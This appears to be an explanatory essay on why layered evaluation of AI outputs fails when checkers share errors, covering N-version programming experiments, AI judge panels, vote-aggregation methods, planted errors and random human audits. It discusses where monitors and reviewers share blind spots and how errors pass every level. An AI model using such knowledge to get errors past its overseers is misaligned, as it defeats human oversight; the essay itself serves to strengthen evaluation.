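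People can also cause parts that look separate to fail together. Downer describes an airliner that had trouble with several engines at once because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each. An organisation has a similar weakness if several departments rely on one person's summary of a project.

People who rely on backups can dismiss evidence that all of them have failed. The aviation industry once thought the loss of all four engines on a Boeing 747 so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. A reviewer who knows that three earlier levels approved a piece of work has a similar reason to doubt their own objection.

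The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that extra guards could make nuclear sites less secure, because each new guard might be an insider who helps a thief. If each guard has a 0.1% chance of being such an insider, a group of five has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one. Guards may also pay less attention when they expect others to be watching, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. The last two problems also apply to layered evaluation, where a person may skim an output because a model has checked it, and a developer may release a system sooner because it has passed several levels.

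An extra part can also do damage. Downer imagines an unreliable aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8%, and with four it is about 3.9%, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the added protection. An extra checker can do similar harm if it can change an output. In Jin and colleagues' five-round loop, for example, the feedback lowered accuracy.

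### Twenty-seven programmers

Knight and Leveson published the classic test of human independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at one American university and eighteen at another each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. From a set of simulated radar points, the program had to determine 241 true-or-false results, including whether to launch an interceptor.

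The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that the tests would not filter out mistakes the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

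Individually, the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. That is about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

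About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the second failed only in cases where the first also failed.

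Different backgrounds did not prevent these overlaps. The participants with degrees had studied subjects from mathematics and physics to biology and management science. Every common fault identified in the first analysis involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at two major research laboratories, made several of the same mistakes as others.

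Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later found, in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), that even different mistakes could make programs fail on the same inputs, because some inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the problem. They concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce such failures.

Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might remove mostly the mistakes unique to one program and leave the ones that programs share. If so, an organisation that chose all its reviewers with the same exam could end up with people who were individually excellent but shared weaknesses the exam didn't test for.

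The result comes from one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, 21 of whom had worked for less than a year outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson concluded that duplication may add less reliability than it would if failures were independent, not that it is useless.

### The same task for coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents, keeping the original specification, the 200-case entry test and the million random cases. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test.

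The circle mistake described earlier was the main cause of these programs' 429 joint failures. If three points lie almost in a line, the circle through all three can be enormous even though a small one would cover them. A program that uses that larger circle incorrectly reports that the points don't fit inside a small one.

The published counts are consistent only if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases and two others shared the remaining ten. The 18 included programs in all three languages but none from OpenAI's Codex tool, whose 11 programs never failed.

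Changing the coding tool made little difference when both programs in a pair had failures. They failed on exactly the same cases in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools.

### Why the z-scores do not rank people and models

The z-score only tests whether failures are independent and does not measure how strongly they overlap. The lower z-score in the 2026 repetition (29.2, compared with 100.5 in the 1986 experiment) therefore does not by itself show that the agents' programs were more independent.

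Ron and colleagues found z-scores of 81, 187 and 253 for the Python, Rust and Pascal programs taken separately, although each group had almost the same number of joint failures as the full set. The expected number of joint failures was only 2.7 for the 13 Pascal programs but 115 for all 48 programs. A few hundred joint failures therefore produce a much higher z-score in the smaller group, even though the underlying mistake is the same.

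The z-score also counts a case only once, whether two or 18 programs fail on it. In the human experiment, five or more programs failed together on only 119 of the 1,255 cases. In the repetition, 18 programs failed together on 419 of the 429 cases.

A better measure for layered evaluation is how often a second program fails on cases where the first failed. The published failure counts are enough to calculate this rate and the number of failures that remain when three programs vote. In the next table, a group of three fails on a case if at least two of its members fail.

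| Results from a million cases | People, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected with independent failures | about 127 | 115 |
| z-score | 100.5 | 29.2 |
| Second program also fails | 1.8% | 15% |
| Average failures of three programs voting | 37 | 131 |

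On these measures, the ranking reverses, and programs written by people appear more independent than those written by agents. A typical program written by a person failed almost twice as often as one written by an agent, but voting removed about 95% of the people's failures and only 66% of the agents'. In each experiment, one very bad program accounted for about half of all failures. Without those two programs, the chance that a second program fails when one has already failed is at most 4% for people and about 30% for agents.

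Voting corrected almost none of the agents' common mistake. On the 419 cases, the average program failed 157 times and the average group of three failed 131 times. Nearly all of the improvement came from removing the other 230 failures, most of which came from the one very bad program. Fewer than half of the programs made the circle mistake, so a large enough panel of them would outvote it, but a panel of five would still fail about 111 times on average.

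The comparison is limited because the agents' figures depend almost entirely on one geometric mistake, which a single extra sentence in the specification might have prevented. Many of the 48 programs also came from the same model in different languages, so the agents were less varied than 48 separate programmers would be.

The results also depend on how researchers generate the test cases. The Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) reports that drawing the radar points from a different distribution raised the failure rate of some of the agents' programs by up to 3.9 times. Writing a program is also a different task from checking one, so neither experiment directly shows how often two reviewers would miss the same fault.

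### Human votes in the nine-judge study

Kohli found that simulated panels of people had about twice as many effective votes as the nine AI judges. Because Kohli used ten human labels for each pair, the next table also gives the effective votes for a panel of nine people, and the correlation between errors that each effective-vote count implies under Kish's formula.

| Dataset | People, panel of ten | People, panel of nine | Models, panel of nine | Correlation, people | Correlation, models |
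|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 5.79 | 5.5 | 2.18 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| SNLI | 4.78 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 4.03 | 3.9 | 2.48 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The difference in panel size hardly matters, but the way Kohli built the human panels does. For each sentence pair, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pooled labels of a hundred annotators. Each simulated person's labels therefore come from many real people. If two annotators had applied the same wrong rule throughout, the simulation would remove the correlation between their errors. The only shared error left to measure comes from some sentence pairs being harder than others.

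Kohli also scored people against their own majority. If 90 out of 100 people misread a sentence the same way, their label counts as correct, and the ten who read it properly count as wrong. By this definition, people can't have a blind spot that most of them share, but models can, because Kohli scored the models against the people's majority.

Carelessness can also raise the number of effective votes. An annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button makes errors that nobody else shares, which lowers the correlation between annotators but also makes that annotator less accurate. A fairer comparison would follow the same people across all the items and score both the people and the models against answers that neither group had supplied.

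### Forecasts and the shared outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares the 0.77 error correlation of its three AI models with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, not from forecasts on the same questions, and it was almost certainly calculated differently or for a different kind of task.

The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a true probability q and several forecasters each give q plus an independent misjudgement that averages zero. All their errors contain the same gap between q and the outcome, so the correlation is:

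correlation = U / (U + V)

Here U is the average of q(1 − q), the unavoidable part of the squared error, and V is the variance of one forecaster's misjudgements. If every event has a 60% chance of happening, U is 0.24. If the forecasters' misjudgements are typically 20 percentage points, V is 0.04, and the correlation is 0.24 / 0.28 = 0.86. This is higher than the correlation for the three models, even though the forecasters' misjudgements are independent.

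In this setting, the correlation can't fall below 0.5, however inconsistent the forecasters are. Forecasts must lie between 0 and 1, and if they average q, their variance can't exceed q(1 − q), so V is never larger than U. By the same calculation, only people whose forecasts were badly wrong on average could have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

Subtracting one forecast from another cancels out the outcome, so differences between forecasts avoid this problem. The models' published accuracy, bias and error correlations imply that any two models' forecasts typically differed by about 25 to 30 percentage points. That is a lot of disagreement for models that the study describes as acting like a single oracle. A fair comparison with humans would need the same figure for individual people on the same questions.

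The study also compares the biases of people and models. Across five topics, such as technology and health, the average errors of human forecasters and models correlated at 0.87 on questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and at −0.28 on later ones. The study attributes the earlier correlation to models inheriting human biases from their training text. If so, a human reviewer would be less independent of a model than the difference between a brain and a computer program suggests.

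But the shared outcomes could also produce this pattern. People and models both overestimated the technology questions by about 25 points, and only 16 of those questions came from before the launch. If unusually few of those events happened, everyone who forecast them would look too optimistic. The study lists one set of biases for the models, and about three quarters of the questions used to measure them come from before the launch. The models' biases would therefore match the earlier human errors better than the later ones even if nobody's thinking had changed.

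### People and models in one chain

Kohli leaves open whether panels that combine people and models would provide more effective votes. One result already reported partly shows how often people catch errors that models jointly miss. In the study of product listings by Scarinci and colleagues, an expert overturned 12 of 400 labels that most of the 21 AI checkers had supported, but none of the 100 that all 21 had supported. Because the expert's verdict was final, this test could not reveal errors that the expert also missed.

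All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI sentence pairs. This can't show how well people catch errors the models share. The reference label is the most common answer among the hundred annotators, so as a group they are right on all 51 by definition.

Even a fairly inaccurate person can be a useful second checker if their errors have little to do with the model's. Suppose a model misses 10% of wrong outputs. A second model with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.39 would reduce this to 4.5%. A person who misses 20%, with a correlation of only 0.1, would reduce it to:

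0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.032, or 3.2%

The person would keep this advantage over the second model as long as they missed fewer than about 30% of wrong outputs. However, the correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because none of the comparisons above measured how often a person and a model miss the same wrong outputs.

Human reviewers can lose this advantage by deferring to the model. If the person accepts the model's verdict without checking in half of cases and checks properly in the rest, the joint miss rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 3.2% = 6.6%, which is worse than with the second model. To match the second model, the person has to check independently in about four fifths of cases. Hiding the model's verdict until the person has recorded their own would remove this source of overlap.

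*The Oracle's Fingerprint* includes one test of whether people deferred to AI models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Human forecasts on the platform Metaculus moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes. After adjusting for the movement towards outcomes, the study found that people moved only about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between the human and model forecasts. The effect was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight move away from the models to a move of about 0.7 points towards them.

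The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and nobody recorded which forecasters had consulted a model. Metaculus users are experienced, and their combined forecasts were more accurate than any of the three models'. A reviewer who checks an AI system's work in an unfamiliar field has more reason to defer to it than they did.

Attention is another limit. Downer points out that people are poor at watching stable systems for very rare failures, because the work is boring and gives them little practice at stepping in. A human reviewer at the end of an accurate chain has this job. If earlier levels leave one wrong output in every thousand, a person who reads fifty a day will see one about every four weeks.

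People can also read only a small share of what models produce. If they review a random 1% of the outputs that all the models approved, they can catch at most about 1% of the errors that all the models missed, even if their errors are completely independent of the models' errors. A small sample is more useful for discovering that a blind spot exists. If the models approve 200 wrong outputs of the same kind, a 1% sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one.

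## Can shared errors be found or corrected without independent checkers?

Without independent checkers, shared errors can be found and corrected only in part. If every checker approves the same wrong output, the verdicts are the same as they would be for a correct one, so no calculation on the verdicts alone can distinguish the two cases. Statistical methods can correct for some overlap in the checkers' errors when the methods' assumptions about the checkers hold. Finding the errors that all the checkers share requires outside evidence, such as planted mistakes, a program that runs the code, or a person who reviews a random sample of approved outputs.

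### One set of votes, two possible truths

Suppose three checkers judge the same 1,000 outputs. The table shows their votes and two possible accounts of which outputs are wrong.

| Checkers that approve | Outputs | Wrong outputs, first account | Wrong outputs, second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 850 | 0 | 85 |
| Two | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first account, the majority is right about every output. In the second, the checkers share a blind spot, and the majority approves 85 of the 205 wrong outputs. The votes are the same in both accounts, so any statistic computed from the votes is also the same.

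Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a general version of this limit. They assume that the checkers all judge an output only through a shared representation of it, such as the features that similar training taught them to notice. If some right and wrong outputs look alike in that representation, adding checkers cannot reduce the panel's error rate below a certain minimum. If the representation fully determines the panel's verdict, the same votes are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

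*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that numerical scores have the same problem. If three judges give an essay 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, the essay may deserve an 8, or all three may have overrated an essay that deserves a 5.

Logic can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims so that exactly one of each pair was true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both accept only the false claim, this check misses the error, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that accept only the true one.

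On four datasets, such contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, after adjustment for the models' tendency to answer "yes". The check reveals less as models become more consistent, because a consistent model can be wrong without contradicting itself.

### Weighting votes that are not independent

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published what became a standard method for combining verdicts when nobody knows the right answers. The method can also be applied to AI checkers.

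1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each checker's verdicts with these guesses to estimate how often it approves right and wrong outputs.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each output is right, which gives more weight to checkers that seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method assumes that the checkers' errors are independent given the true answer. If four of seven checkers are copies of one model, they form the majority whenever they agree, so each appears accurate and the method gives it more weight.

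Dependence can even turn two approvals into evidence against an output. Suppose two related checkers behave as follows.

| Verdicts of the two checkers | If the output is right | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 30% | 40% |
| Only one approves | 60% | 10% |
| Neither approves | 10% | 50% |

Each of the two checkers approves 60% of right outputs and 45% of wrong ones, so approval from one checker is evidence that an output is right. But if right and wrong outputs are equally common, an output that both approve has a 57% chance of being wrong. A method that assumed the checkers were independent would give it a 64% chance of being right.

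Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, propose a method that takes such patterns into account. An Ising model originally described magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Here it describes how pairs of judges tend to vote. If vⱼ is 1 when judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label y, is proportional to:

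exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ wⱼₖvⱼvₖ)

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs. hⱼ reflects judge j's own tendency to vote yes, and the coupling wⱼₖ reflects how much judges j and k tend to vote yes together. Both can depend on y. If the couplings are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the overlap. If the couplings differ, as in the example of the two related checkers, the best rule also depends on which pairs voted yes together.

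The method needs no answer key. Much like Dawid and Skene's, it alternates between estimating the labels and estimating these numbers. At the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Balasubramanian and colleagues reported its accuracy with about ten judges from four developers. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate.

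| Task | Weighted vote that assumes independence | Ising, same couplings for both labels | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The version with separate couplings gained 6 to 10 percentage points over the independent weighting. In an earlier test with six judges, it gained 7 to 8 points.

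### The nine judges again

Kohli found much smaller gains from better ways of combining the votes of nine judges. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the simple majority's 72.0%, and made almost no difference on SNLI or RewardBench. It did best on AlphaNLI, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. That closed about 11% of the gap to the 96.3% predicted for independent judges, and no other stable method closed more on any dataset.

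Kohli also weighted the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, and gained at most 0.2 points. Weights chosen to reduce the correlated error closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree:

- **Method:** Kohli did not test an Ising model, so the nine judges' votes may contain patterns that the other methods could not use.
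- **Type of error:** Some shared errors are easier to correct than others. If all the judges are too quick to call a comment toxic, requiring more votes for that label will help. If they misread the same sentence, it won't.
- **Yardstick:** Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the gain over other ways of combining votes, while Kohli measured progress towards independence. Kohli also compared the panel with its best single judge, which beat every aggregation method on three of the four datasets.

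Running the Ising method on Kohli's votes would show how much the choice of method matters, but it could not remove all the errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI labels, and 9.1% of those, about 29, were wrong. A rule that uses only the votes must treat pairs with identical votes the same way, so it could correct those 29 only by also rejecting correct labels that received the same votes.

The right answer can also be among the votes with no obvious way to identify it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. When models were wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

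### What has to be true for aggregation to work

These methods sort outputs into two hidden groups and treat one as right and the other as wrong. The votes are not enough to confirm that the groups differ in correctness. The split might instead be between long and short answers, or between familiar and unfamiliar topics.

Correcting for a suspected bias can also make a judge's results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed a judge's preference for longer answers, which helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality. On another test, where the reference ranking also favoured longer answers, the method found 52% of the best two answers after the correction, down from 58%. Knowing which case applies requires information from outside the judge.

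Even if two groups do represent right and wrong, a method still has to identify which is which. It usually assumes that checkers approve right outputs more often than wrong ones. It also needs the dependence between the checkers to have a simple form. For example, *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) estimates shared error by assuming that it all comes from one common factor, and describes this assumption as untestable.

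### Repeated verdicts from one model

The same difficulties arise when one model judges each item several times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer, under three different prompts. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts on each answer were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

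Zhang and Martinez first fitted a model that treats the ten verdicts as independent given whether the answer is correct. When a checker accepts a wrong answer all ten times, the model therefore gives the answer a near-certain probability of being correct. It underestimated the checkers' total error rate in all 42 combinations of checker, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

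They then used the beta-binomial model described earlier, in which each answer has its own chance of acceptance. On the balanced set, its 95% intervals contained the actual false acceptance rate about 90% of the time but were about twelve times as wide. The wider intervals are realistic because ten nearly identical verdicts provide little information about how often the checker is wrong.

The beta-binomial model needs at least five verdicts per answer to estimate the error rates and the correlation together. It also requires the checker to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, and works poorly if the two rates are close. In seven of the 42 combinations, the checker accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, and the beta-binomial model ranked the answers worse than chance.

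Having humans label 10% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points when the checker was better than chance. Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled answers to match the overall mix of right and wrong, so a random sample would help somewhat less. The labels did not help the model tell which of the remaining answers were wrong, because a label on one answer does not improve the verdict on another.

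### How many true labels a judge can replace

A developer who only wants to know how often a model is right can combine an AI judge's verdicts on many outputs with true labels for a few. The labelled outputs show how far the judge's verdicts are off on average, and subtracting that bias gives a corrected estimate.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, the best unbiased method makes each true label worth at most this many:

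1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge marks outputs correctly no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of true labels required, however many outputs it marks.

For example, suppose the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, so each makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. In the best case, the judge catches all the model's errors and wrongly flags 100 correct outputs. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the developer needs about 560 true labels instead of 1,000. If the judge misses 50 of the model's errors and wrongly flags 50 correct outputs, ρ² is 0.20 and the developer needs about 800.

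Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and on ratings of chatbot answers. With simple right-or-wrong marks, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, as when a checker only has to substitute a solution into the equation.

The theorem concerns a model's average score, so it doesn't limit how many individual errors a checker can catch. But it means a developer who checks a new model with a copy of itself, or with an older, weaker model from the same family, will still need about as many true labels as before, to within a factor of two.

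### Disagreement as a warning signal

Disagreement between two models can indicate that an answer needs attention, even when nobody knows which model is right. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a sensitive version of this signal. One model writes an answer, and a second reads it and computes how probable it would have found each piece of the text. If the answer has T pieces and the second model gives piece t the probability pₜ, the signal is:

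exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

The signal is high when the second model gives the answer a low probability. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5 7B gave that year a low probability.

Gorbett and Jana tested signals for detecting a model's wrong answers. They measured how often each signal ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would score 0.5. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, a second model's surprise at the first model's answer averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics, at 0.62 against 0.58. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing it with the first model's answer scored 0.90 on the mathematics questions, but takes more computation.

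The signal depends on the second model not sharing the error. For one pair on MMLU, average surprise was nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as in the other cases, including those where both were wrong. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which were almost equally accurate on a set of trivia questions, the signal scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. All seven models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion weights.

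A short calculation from *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows why disagreement reveals nothing about shared error. Suppose each of J judges has an error made up of a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. Then:

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

The shared part raises the first quantity but does not appear in the second. Low disagreement can therefore accompany a large shared error.

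*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) describes a case in which agreement among one model's repeated answers guarantees that the answer is correct. If no single wrong answer ever accounts for more than half of the model's wrong answers on a question, any answer given more than half the time must be right. But a model with a blind spot tends to repeat one particular wrong answer, which can violate this condition, and checking the condition on a new question would require knowing the right answer.

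### Planted errors

A developer can directly measure how often all levels miss the same error by inserting known errors into outputs and counting how many pass every level. This requires no assumption about how the checkers depend on one another, and it also shows which kinds of error each level misses.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) planted eight kinds of fault in rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking answers. Claude Opus 4.8 examined 480 faulty rubrics and 60 sound ones, and correctly identified the fault, or its absence, in 56.7% of them. A simple statistical classifier identified the fault in 75.0% of the faulty rubrics, but it had the advantage of using 17 measurements of how each rubric differed from the original, and it had been trained on labelled examples of the same faults.

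The catch rate from a test with planted errors applies to natural errors only if they resemble the planted ones. Suppose the levels of evaluation together catch 90 of 100 planted errors and also find 72 natural ones. If natural errors were equally easy to catch, there would be 80 of them, and the levels would have missed 8. But suppose there are 100 natural errors, including 20 of a kind that every level misses and nobody thought to plant. The levels catch 90% of the other 80, which is again 72, and miss 28 in total.

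People tend to plant errors they can imagine, but a blind spot may contain errors nobody has thought of. Planted errors also haven't passed the checks a model makes while it works, so they may be easier to notice than the errors the model leaves behind. The same caution applies to the Ising method's result on summaries, because the wrong summaries in that test were artificial.

A better set of test cases would include real errors that earlier audits or users found, but it would still leave out errors that nobody has found.

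### Running code and checking proofs

Some outputs can be checked without relying on a model's judgement. A computer can run a program on test inputs, and a proof assistant can check each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. A mistaken belief that leads every model to approve a faulty step doesn't change the result of either check.

These checks still depend on what people or models ask them to verify. A proof assistant confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but the statement may not express what the user meant. If one model writes both a program and its tests, it may misread the specification the same way in both. Tests from another source can also miss a fault. Each of the 18 programs with the circle mistake had passed 200 tests before it failed.

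Automatic checks can also fail without anyone noticing. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that never ran and a repeated evaluation that recreated the wrong test environment, both of which produced results that looked ordinary. Testing a grader on a few outputs, some known to be right and some known to be wrong, would reveal if it isn't running.

When no exact check exists, a developer may use a stronger model's scores as the reference. Errors in those scores then look like errors that all the judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that using two references can remove this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. It recommends references that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, because two related models would probably share errors.

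### Random audits of approved outputs

The most general remedy is for people to review a random sample of the outputs that every level approved. If 5% of unanimous approvals are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains no wrong output is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A reviewer who recognises every error in the sample therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Rarer errors require larger samples, as the next table shows.

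| Share of approvals that are wrong | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the earlier example of three checkers, auditing 29 unanimous approvals would probably show which account is true, because 10% of those approvals are wrong under one account and none are wrong under the other. Chang and Zhang point out that the required sample does not grow with the number of checkers. It also hardly depends on the number of outputs.

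Finding an error takes fewer audits than measuring how common errors are. If 3 of 60 audited outputs are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. If none of the 60 is wrong, the true rate could still be close to 5%.

A human reviewer can also miss errors. If the reviewer recognises only half of the wrong outputs, the chance of finding at least one in 60 audits drops from 95% to 78%, and it takes about 119 audits to return it to 95%. If the reviewer shares the checkers' blind spot, auditing more outputs won't reveal the errors it hides.

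Many systems send people only the outputs that a checker has flagged. Reviewing those outputs reveals the checker's false alarms but not how many errors it missed. In an example from Chang and Zhang, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of them. The experts haven't read the other 800, so those 120 could be all of the acceptable papers or as few as 13% of them.

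Comparing which papers each reviewer found can narrow that range. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found another 6. The second therefore found 6 of the first reviewer's 36, or one sixth. If its finds were independent of the first reviewer's, it would also have found a sixth of the acceptable papers the first missed. It found 30 of those, so the first would have missed 180, including 150 that the second also missed.

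If papers that one reviewer finds are also easier for the other to find, at least 150 acceptable papers are missing, and the AI reviewers found at most 44% of all acceptable papers. The same calculation works when checkers flag faults and people confirm them. It gives only a minimum, because faults in a shared blind spot do not appear in the counts. It can also fail if the checkers specialise in different kinds of fault. Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs requires neither assumption.

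Developers can find more errors per audit by choosing outputs that look suspicious. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of two models to rank the claims that both accepted. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the most suspicious tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The detector was much less reliable on kinds of data it had not been trained on, and even on familiar kinds it may miss an entire blind spot. Developers who use such a detector therefore still need to audit some approved outputs at random.
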